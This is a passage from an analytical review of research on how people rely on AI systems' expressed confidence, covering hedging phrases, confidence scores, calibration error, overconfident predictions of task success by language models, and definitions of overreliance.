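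| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures for single phrases are imprecise because each comes from only 25 people. For example, the observed rate for "I think it's" was 44%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 63%. Some people relied on the phrases in the middle of the table and others did not. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) likewise notes that people differ substantially in how they read hedging language.

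In later versions of the game, participants gained one point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, relying on him earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. In Bansal's game, the threshold was 80%. Participants knew that the points did not affect their pay, so a wrong choice cost them even less than the 2 cents at stake in the census task.

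### Plain statements count as confident

Across all the phrases, people relied on 89.4% of confident openings and 9.5% of doubtful ones. They relied on 86.3% of plain statements such as "The answer is", which contain no marker. With so few participants, the three-point gap between confident and plain statements could easily be due to chance.

By these figures, people would almost always rely less overall on an AI that started adding markers of confidence or doubt to its plain statements. If a share *q* of the markers were confident and the rest doubtful, people would rely on 89.4*q* + 9.5(1 − *q*) per cent of its answers. This exceeds the 86.3% for plain statements only when *q* is above 96%. If half the markers were confident, reliance would fall to about 49%. In the larger experiment on confidence scores, by contrast, showing the score raised delegation.

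The two comparisons aren't quite alike, though. In the image experiment, one group never saw any scores. Zhou's participants saw plain statements mixed in with doubtful ones, which may have made the plain ones seem more certain. A group that saw only plain statements might have relied on them less.

Hedging has a similar effect when people judge particular steps in a shared task. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could accept or reject a partner's turns. When the researchers hedged every incorrect turn and no correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed. They then used an automatic method that placed hedges less accurately. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for correct turns that the method hedged by mistake, and rose from 56% to 62% for incorrect turns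 that it missed. This small rise is consistent with people taking a missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges in an AI's search answers made people less willing to act on those answers but made their own answers more accurate. However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which people trusted an AI more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

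### Learning what the phrases are worth

Zhou and colleagues also ran three versions of the game with feedback, each with 25 new participants and 50 questions. Marvin answered half the questions correctly. Participants apparently saw Marvin's whole reply, including the city it named, so strictly speaking these versions tested advice-taking. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu would struggle to judge whether the named city was right, and would still have to rely mainly on the phrase.

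In the calibrated version, Marvin used confident phrases only with right answers and doubtful ones only with wrong answers. People relied on 94% of confident answers and 7% of doubtful ones in the early rounds, and on about 99% and 1% after 20 rounds. They made the right choice 97% of the time overall.

In the overconfident version, Marvin used confident phrases for five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Each wrong answer named the country's largest city other than the capital. In those rounds, people relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% were right, and they relied on the wrong ones 73% of the time. Marvin's phrases were accurate in the last 30 rounds.

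Relying on Marvin's confident answers was sensible under the scoring rule, though Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. About ten of the 15 confident answers were right, so relying on all of them would have earned an average of about a third of a point per answer. A person who relied on every confident answer and no doubtful ones would have chosen correctly in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time, so most of their losses in these rounds came from Marvin's misleading phrases rather than from responding to them poorly.

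In the last 30 rounds, following the phrases would have led to the right choice every time, but people chose correctly only 86% of the time, making about four mistakes. They relied on 9% of doubtful answers, compared with 3% in what was presumably the calibrated version. If half of the last 30 answers were right, relying on doubtful answers explains only one or two of the four mistakes. The rest must have come from rejecting confident answers that were right. So the lasting effect of early overconfidence was mostly that people relied on the AI too little.

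Early underconfidence did less lasting damage. When Marvin attached doubtful phrases to five right answers in the first 20 rounds, people chose correctly only 66% of the time, but they recovered to 98% in the last 30. This may be because people remember relying on a wrong answer, which visibly loses them a point, better than passing up a right one, which leaves their score unchanged.

These results come from small groups, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. In the overconfident version, this could also have removed some of the people Marvin misled most, so the true harm may have been larger.

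### The same phrase from a different system

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of game to test whether a phrase means the same thing whichever AI uses it. They ran three experiments, each with 50 new participants. Participants never saw the AI's answers, and again their pay did not depend on their score.

In one experiment, participants played with two AIs that both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 of their 30 answers. One AI used confident phrases for the other ten, and the other used doubtful ones. When the AI used a moderate phrase, people relied on it 52.4% of the time if it was the more confident AI and 57.4% if it was the less confident one. "I'm pretty sure" may sound less confident from an AI that usually sounds certain than from one that usually sounds unsure.

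The paper reports overwhelming statistical significance for this difference, but the test counts 1,000 computer resamplings of the data as new observations. A rough calculation, assuming the 1,000 choices about each AI's moderate phrases are independent, gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the five-point difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

People still preferred the more confident AI. They rated its competence at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the less confident one, and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with about 40%. When an AI expresses more doubt, people can therefore rely more on the answers it gives with moderate confidence, but be less willing to use it at all.

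Wording that has nothing to do with the answer also had a small effect. In another experiment, one of two otherwise identical AIs began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" This raised reliance by about 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot between people and was largest among those who thought the greeting made the AI seem more competent. Perceived competence explained 33% of this variation, compared with 7% for warmth and 6% for seeming human. But people gave these ratings after playing, so relying on the AI more may have led them to rate it higher.

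In the third experiment, people relied more on AIs that answered questions about mathematics than on those that answered questions about law:

| Type of phrase | College mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 49.6% |
| Doubtful | 14.6% | 7.3% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be good at calculation. The questions could also explain the difference, because a participant who can't follow a question about polynomials has more reason to seek help than one who half-remembers some law.

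Wang and Hu (2026) re-examined these figures in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* The original researchers had not released individual choices, so Wang and Hu used an approximate method. They found that only eight of the 30 possible comparisons between subjects showed a difference clearly larger than chance would produce, and all eight were between mathematics or algebra and a non-mathematical subject. They also tried replacing the human participants with language models, but even the closest model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average, so repeating these experiments still requires people.

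### From reliance to risk

Rathi and colleagues extended the game to other languages and combined people's reliance with AI error rates. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Everyone answered 30 questions in each of their two languages, again seeing only the opening of the AI's reply.

To estimate what this reliance could cost, the researchers defined

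overreliance risk = (share of confident phrases people rely on) × (share of confidently phrased answers that are wrong).

People relied on 66.34% of confident phrases in English, and 11.26% of the answers GPT-4o gave with such phrases were wrong. At these rates, people would rely on a wrong answer about seven times for every 100 confidently phrased answers (0.6634 × 0.1126 = 0.0747).

| Language | Reliance on confident phrases | GPT-4o's errors among them | Overreliance risk |
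|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The English figure in the reliance column is an average over all three groups, so comparing it with the other figures mixes differences between languages with differences between people. It is fairer to compare each person's choices in their two languages. Compared this way, people relied on confident phrases about as much in French as in English, somewhat less in German, and more in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied more on doubtful phrases in Japanese than in English. Speakers of Japanese hedge often, so listeners may learn less from a hedge.

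The risk is also measured per confident phrase, so it doesn't account for how often the AI uses one. When GPT-4o added a marker at the researchers' request, the marker was confident in 42% of English answers and 53% of German ones. In Japanese, 59% were doubtful, so at most 41% were confident. Multiplying the risk per phrase by these shares gives a risk per answer of about 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, so Japanese is the riskiest language per phrase but not per answer.

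Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. If people are more cautious with questions that look hard, and the AI makes more mistakes on those, the estimated risk is too high. The rates also come from different kinds of questions, the error rate from academic multiple-choice questions and the reliance rate from questions about capitals.

The English reliance rate is well below the 89% in the first experiment, perhaps because the participants and phrases were different. But people again relied heavily on plain statements, which was the most surprising finding of the first experiment. This time they relied on them even more than on confident phrases.

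### How newer models phrase their certainty

The formula leaves out plain statements, although newer models still make most of their mistakes in them. In May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). They asked each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to state their confidence.

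About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Only 2% used a strong phrase such as "definitely", and the other 73% were mostly plain statements or contained mild qualifiers such as "likely". The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so a hedge was a weak sign of error. When the key detail was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they were wrong 52% of the time. They did not hedge those mistakes significantly more often.

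The formula gives a much larger risk for unhedged answers. About 40% of them were wrong, and if people relied on them as often as on plain statements in the first experiment, the risk would be 0.863 × 0.402, or about 35%. This probably overstates the risk in everyday use, because half the questions were deliberately incomplete and people rely less on answers containing "likely". But it suggests that measuring only confident phrases misses most of the problem.

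Models may write this way partly because of how developers train them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings and scores a chatbot's replies during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases −1.86. Training against such scores would push a chatbot towards plain statements, which users take as confident.

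Even when newer models hedge, their choice of phrase conveys little about how confident they are. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers agreed. Within a task, the average confidence behind different phrases was similar, and the confidence behind any one phrase changed from task to task. The ranking of phrases by confidence was fairly stable across tasks, but for most models this depended largely on counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

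However, people respond strongly to the exact wording. In the first experiment, they relied on the AI 44% of the time when it said "I think it's" and 80% of the time when it said "I'm pretty certain it's." If a model uses both phrases when it is about equally confident, much of that difference in reliance is unjustified.

Giving a model the numbers doesn't fully solve this. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated probabilities and asked them to choose the best description from a list ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but they did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities, even when the researchers supplied the key figures directly.

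### Why words and numbers may differ

The most obvious difference is the starting rate, which in the threshold model determines whether information about confidence raises or lowers delegation. People delegated about 20% of images when they saw no confidence score, but relied on 86% of plain statements about capitals. The large gap between these rates needs an explanation.

Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Participants in the census task were right 65% of the time on their own, so they had a reasonable answer to fall back on. Hardly anyone knows the capitals in Zhou's game, so even a mediocre AI would do better than a guess.

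Participants in the experiments on scores had also answered each case before deciding whether to delegate, so delegating meant giving up their own answer. Players of the trivia game had no answer to give up, and relying on the AI saved them from looking one up. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues could also delegate without answering first, and they still classified most images themselves. They could name most everyday objects without help, or thought they could.

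Doubtful phrases may also express more doubt than low scores can. Scores in the census task stopped at 50% because there were only two possible answers. A question about a country's cities has many possible answers, so "I'm not sure, maybe it's" could mean a 10% chance of being right. This could help explain why people rejected nine out of ten doubtful openings but hardly changed their behaviour at the lowest confidence scores.

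People read confidence into a plain statement, perhaps because in conversation they expect an unsure speaker to say so. They don't expect a number beside every answer, so they infer nothing in particular from a missing score. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that human advisers used hedging words roughly 40% more often than the two language models it tested. A listener who judges an AI by human standards would therefore tend to overestimate its confidence.

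People also choose such phrases for reasons other than confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how speakers hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and use strong phrases to persuade. A listener has to guess whether a phrase reflects confidence, politeness or an attempt to persuade, whereas people don't say "70%" to be polite.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same cases with scores, phrases or neither, and having only half of the people answer first. If the starting rate matters more, scores should also lower delegation on obscure capitals, and confident phrases should raise it on census records. If conversational habits matter more, people who see neither should delegate more when the AI replies in sentences than when it appears as a classifier with a button.

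## What happens when the stated confidence is wrong?

An overconfident AI leads people to delegate cases they would have handled better themselves, and an underconfident one leads them to keep cases the AI would have handled better. Without feedback, people mostly fail to notice either problem. Language models still tend to overstate their chance of success before they start a task, in some tests by more than 50 percentage points.

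### Measuring miscalibration

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts an AI's answers into bands by confidence score. In each band, she finds the gap between the average score and the share of answers that were right, ignoring whether the score was too high or too low. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger bands counting for more:

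ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average score − accuracy|,

where the sum runs over the bands, *n* is the number of cases in a band and *N* is the number in total.

Suppose two AIs each handle 100 cases, stating 60% confidence on half of them and 90% on the other half. The 60% figure is wrong for one AI, and the 90% figure is wrong for the other.

| | AI with wrong low scores | AI with wrong high scores |
|---|---|---|
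| Accuracy on the 50 cases scored 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the 50 cases scored 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| ECE | 10 points | 10 points |
| Final accuracy of a person who is right on 80% of cases and delegates above that score | 85% | 75% |

Each AI has a 20-point gap in one band and none in the other, so both have an ECE of 10 points. But the person in the last row gains five points from one AI and loses five from the other. She never delegates the cases scored 60%, so it doesn't affect her if the AI would get only 40% of them right.

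Under the threshold rule, a wrong score harms her only when the score and the AI's true accuracy fall on opposite sides of her own accuracy, 80%. If the score is 90% but the AI is right 70% of the time, she delegates and loses ten points of expected accuracy on each case. If the AI is underconfident, with a score of 70% when it is right 90% of the time, she keeps the case and also loses ten points. The loss depends on the gap between the AI's true accuracy and hers, rather than on how wrong the score is. For example, a score of 99% from an AI that is right 79% of the time is off by 20 points but lowers her expected accuracy by only one point, while a score of 81% from an AI that is right half the time lowers it by 30.

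Which error is worse also depends on what she would do without scores. If she would decide every case herself, scores that are too low only make her miss some of the gain from delegating, while scores that are too high can leave her worse off than if she had worked alone. If she would delegate every case, scores that are too high change nothing, but scores that are too low make her keep cases she should have delegated.

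Comparing an AI's average confidence with its average accuracy can be misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) inferred language models' confidence in their own accuracy from how often they escalated a case instead of acting on it. One model's average confidence was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its confidence was off by 38 points in one direction on loan data and by 27 points in the other on toxic comments.

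Errors in stated confidence can harm a person who delegates, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of cases of every kind, but states 65% or 85% confidence at random, equally often. Its average confidence is correct. Someone who is right 80% of the time will delegate only the cases marked 85%, and accuracy on those cases will fall from 80% to 75%. This happens because she delegates only when the stated confidence is higher than her own accuracy, and in this example those are the cases where it is too high.

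### Experiments with misleading scores

Three experiments have tested how people respond to miscalibrated confidence, and participants could see the AI's answer in all of them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier version of the paper on miscalibrated confidence cited above, asked 252 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and then answered again. The AI was always right on 70% of the photographs, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Half the participants got help in recognising miscalibration. The results for the other half were:

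| AI's average score | Share of the AI's suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident and underconfident AIs had the same ECE, 10 points, but people adopted more suggestions from the overconfident AI than from the calibrated one, and fewer from the underconfident AI. People's gains were much smaller with either than with the calibrated AI. The extra suggestions that people adopted from the overconfident AI must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. Li and colleagues also report rates of misuse and disuse, but these are hard to reconcile with the other results. By their definition, people working with the calibrated AI ignored 73% of its right suggestions when their own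 answer was wrong, yet they adopted 57% of its suggestions overall.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label matched the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on five it was "medium". Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label matched and by 2 points where it was reversed.

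This is more a test of single labels that point the right or wrong way than a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated AIs, because even a calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. Everybody saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

The experiment does show how much seeing the AI's answer can protect people. Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds of a harmful choice with the odds of a helpful one, so a ratio below 1 means people more often chose well. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI gave a wrong one with high confidence, the ratio was 0.46, so most people kept their right answer. They did worse when their first answer was wrong and the AI gave a right one with low confidence. The ratio was then about 6, so most of them rejected the AI's answer.

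If the AI's answer had been hidden, a high-confidence label on a wrong answer would have done more damage, because everyone who delegated would have got the wrong answer. Hiding the answer also makes underconfidence more harmful, because people who see a right answer can recognize it as right even when the AI's confidence is low.

### How trust recovers after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game that was closer to hidden-answer delegation. Participants saw the AI's answers to 60 questions but couldn't check them, because the questions had fictional premises. For each question, they used the AI's confidence score to judge whether its answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned whether the AI had been right.

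Some participants saw reliable confidence scores throughout. For others, the AI got questions 11 to 15 wrong while stating 70% to 100% confidence. People who saw these errors later bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw none, and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. In another group, the AI got those five questions right but stated only 10% to 40% confidence, which did less damage. After the misleading questions, people earned 4.0 cents per question if the AI had been overconfident and 4.2 if it had been underconfident, compared with 5.2 for those who saw no misleading scores. Early overconfidence also had a more lasting effect than early underconfidence in the trivia game that used confident and doubtful phrases.

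Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. People partly relearned how to read the scores but remained cautious. After nine errors, their judgments were right 72% of the time up to the fortieth question and 84% after it. Their bets hardly rose, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who had seen no errors were betting 6.8 cents by then. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that topic and also fell by 0.5 cents on the other.

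Part of this slow recovery was reasonable. Outside the misleading questions, answers with a score above 55% were always right. A participant would have seen about five such answers in the first ten questions, then five confident errors, then about 24 more high-scoring answers that were right. If she kept count, she would have estimated that high-scoring answers were right about 50% of the time as of question 15, and about 85% by the end. Someone who had seen no errors would have estimated 100%.

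These participants learned the outcome every time. Someone who delegates with the answer hidden and gets no feedback has no reason to become more cautious, so she will keep handing cases to an overconfident AI. If she does get feedback, the main danger is that she delegates too little after the AI's confidence scores have become accurate.

### Do people notice without feedback?

After participants had worked with the AI on ten photographs, Li and colleagues asked them whether its confidence was too high, too low or about right. Among those who got no help, only 26% recognised the overconfident AI and 29% the underconfident one. About two thirds of both groups thought the scores were about right.

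Recognition rose to 74% and 76% among people who got help, but the help included telling them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, along with feedback on each practice photograph. Feedback on ten cases could hardly have revealed the problem by itself, because an AI that was right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. A person would need feedback on about 84 cases with similar scores for a ten-point gap to be twice its standard error.

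Knowing about the problem did not solve it either. People who knew that the AI was underconfident adopted only 44.9% of its suggestions, and those who knew it was overconfident adopted 46.1%, compared with 58.8% for the calibrated AI. Participants trusted the answers of both miscalibrated AIs less, though the answers were just as accurate, and the participants' own accuracy still improved less than with the calibrated AI. Someone who knows that every score is ten points too low could instead add ten points and do as well as with a calibrated AI.

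When answers are visible, people can also judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. On questions with two possible answers, someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate AI in 74% of cases and with a 70%-accurate AI in 62%, if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The person might notice this difference over many cases. Participants in the puzzle experiment rated the AI's advice as slightly more useful when the label matched the answer (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatch. Participants may also simply have recognised better advice when they saw it. Neither would be possible if the answers were hidden.

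Feedback at work is often one-sided too. A manager who delegates a case may later find out that the AI got it wrong. If she keeps the case, she learns how her own decision turned out, but not what the AI would have decided. She can therefore discover that an AI is overconfident by relying on it, but she may never discover that one is underconfident, because its low scores may lead her to keep the cases herself. In the larger hidden-answer experiment, feedback strengthened the effect of confidence scores, but it should eventually weaken that effect if the scores are too high.

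### How well language models judge their own answers

Most tests of language models ask for a confidence score together with an answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them now old. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models had to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they stated 34% on average, but the true chance was under 10%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but their accuracy fell faster.

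This pattern is a problem for people deciding what to delegate, because hard cases are often the ones they most want help with. They also can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, since the scores for easy cases need to be raised.

Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on some. They also warn that the ECE depends on how researchers divide the scores into bands. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read values from charts. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98%, and it was right 97% of the time. Fable 5 was equally accurate,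 but its stated confidence averaged only 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 98%, but it was right 84% of the time, so a user who saw only the confidence scores would have preferred it to the more accurate Fable.

### Predicting success before starting

Someone who hands over a whole task needs an estimate made before the work begins, and these estimates are much worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult software tasks. Before an AI agent attempted each task, a separate copy of the same model read the description and the existing code, without running anything, and estimated the agent's chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from the description alone.

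*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its results on unsolved problems. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and stated a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. It resolved nine of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open at the start.

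| Model | Task | Average confidence before starting | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software | 70% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software | 99% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software | 64% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | 86% | 73% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Tmax-9B | Command line | 77% | 55% | Suvarna and colleagues |
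| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line | 80% | 42% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |

The conjectures probably exaggerate the model's overconfidence. The model chose them because its estimates were high, which favours conjectures for which its estimates were too high. But a person who delegates the tasks with the highest confidence scores selects them in the same way.

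Errors this large can easily move a task past someone's threshold for delegating. In the earlier example, a user pays an AI $10 to attempt a task worth $100, and doing the task herself is worth $60 after counting her effort. At Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence of 99%, she would expect delegating to be worth $89. At its true success rate of 22%, delegating is worth only $12 if she can't redo the failures, so she loses an average of $48 per task compared with doing it herself.

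The same stated confidence can also correspond to very different success rates in different models. On one command-line task, the stated confidence was 88% for both GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. A user who had learned to trust an 88% score from GLM-5.2 would be badly misled by the same score from Qwen3.5-9B.

Scores that are far too high can still help if the tasks a model can do tend to score higher than the ones it can't. Researchers measure this by the chance that a random success had a higher score than a random failure, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the conjectures, it was 71%. The model resolved four of the 17 problems it scored at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the scores to decide where to start, as long as she didn't treat them as the actual chances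 of success. In the software tasks, the figure was 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. Requiring a higher score before delegating would barely help a Gemini user, because the tasks it could do scored little higher than those it couldn't.

Confidence stated after the agent has started work is not reliably more accurate. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen only to 65%. In the software tasks, the confidence of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much when the agent was succeeding as when it was failing.

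Experiencing failure helps some models choose better. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. All the models stayed overconfident, but their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. They accepted too many contracts because those estimates were too high, and a user who believed the estimates would delegate too much for the same reason.

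## Is the extra delegation overreliance or automation bias?

The experiments do not show that the extra delegation is overreliance or automation bias. Participants in the census task were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so they probably should have handed over most of the extra cases anyway. In the larger experiment, the extra delegation seems to have helped about as often as it hurt. Participants also saw the confidence score only after answering each case themselves, so it could not have replaced examining the case. When the AI's answer is hidden, automation bias would most likely take that form.

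### Two tests of overreliance

Researchers mostly judge reliance by its outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds the condition that the person's own first answer was right, so following the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When the AI's answers are hidden, a person overrelies by this standard if she delegates a case that the AI gets wrong and she would have got right.

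Under an expectation test, a person overrelies if she delegates when the AI is less likely to be right than she is, given what she could have known when she chose. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draw a similar distinction for visible advice, between "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance. Some definitions don't specify which test applies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts accepting incorrect output as overreliance, but also delegating decisions when it is "inappropriate to do so", which could refer to either test.

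The tests can give different results for the same choice. Suppose someone delegates two sets of 100 cases. In the first set, the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. In the second, these figures are reversed. If her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong in 66 cases in each set, and delegating those doesn't change whether the answer is right. The table shows the other 34 cases in each set.

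| Chance of being right | AI right, person would have been wrong | AI wrong, person would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| AI 90%, person 70% | 27 cases: good choice, good result | 7 cases: good choice, bad result |
| AI 70%, person 90% | 7 cases: poor choice, good result | 27 cases: poor choice, bad result |

The outcome test counts the cases in the right-hand column as overreliance, while the expectation test counts those in the bottom row. Delegating the cases in the top row gains her 20 correct answers, but a researcher using the outcome test would still record seven instances of overreliance.

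She could not have avoided those seven. Someone who sees a wrong answer has a chance of noticing the mistake. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanations improve decisions only if they let people check its answer. In their maze example, a person who learns only that the AI thinks there is a way through must trust it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze herself. Someone deciding whether to delegate to an AI with a hidden answer is in the same position in every case. The expectation test therefore judges her choice more fairly, though the outcome test still measures how much the choice hurt her results.

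The expectation test depends on what the person could have known about the AI's accuracy. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and delegates a case to an AI that states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. If she has had no feedback on the AI's answers, her choice was reasonable and the mistake came from the misleading score. But if she has watched the AI fail on 30 of the last 100 cases with that score, she should have expected it to do worse than she would.

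### What a rise in delegation can show

How often people delegate is not enough to show whether they rely on the AI too much. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases and a person on 70%, and she picks cases to delegate at random. If she delegates 20 cases in 100, then by the outcome test she overrelies on the AI in an average of 1.4 of them and underrelies on it in 21.6 of the cases she keeps. If she delegates 25, overreliance rises to 1.75 cases and underreliance falls to 20.25. Overreliance has increased by a quarter, but she gets one more answer right per 100. If the accuracies were reversed, the same rise in delegation would lead to one fewer right answer per 100.

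Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the outcome test produces a contradiction. When people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the outcome test to such results often find that most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting the AI's mistakes, which the researchers call overreliance.

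Guo and colleagues instead divide the loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. To separate the two, they compare each person with an ideal chooser who follows the AI just as often but always picks the best cases to follow it on. They define these losses for visible advice, using only cases where the person and the AI disagree, but the same division works for all cases when the answer is hidden.

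In the earlier example, a calibrated AI's confidence is 55, 65, 75, 85 or 95%, equally often, and a person is right on 65% of cases whatever the AI's confidence. If she chose perfectly which cases to delegate, she would be right 77% of the time. Suppose she instead picks them at random, and her delegation rises from 20% to 30%.

| | Delegates 20% | Delegates 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy | 67% | 68% |
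| Accuracy of an ideal chooser who delegates as often | 71% | 73% |
| Reliance loss (77% minus the ideal chooser's accuracy) | 6 points | 4 points |
| Discrimination loss (the ideal chooser's accuracy minus hers) | 4 points | 5 points |

She is no better at choosing which cases to delegate, and her discrimination loss has grown, but she is right more often because she had been delegating too little.

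In the larger experiment by Taudien and colleagues, showing the score alone also raised delegation without clearly making it more effective. People delegated 5.5 more images per 100. If the effectiveness measure counts the images on which delegating helped, then delegating helped on about 1.5 of those extra images and made no difference or did harm on the other four. The harm probably cancelled out most of the gain, since the combined performance of human and AI did not improve.

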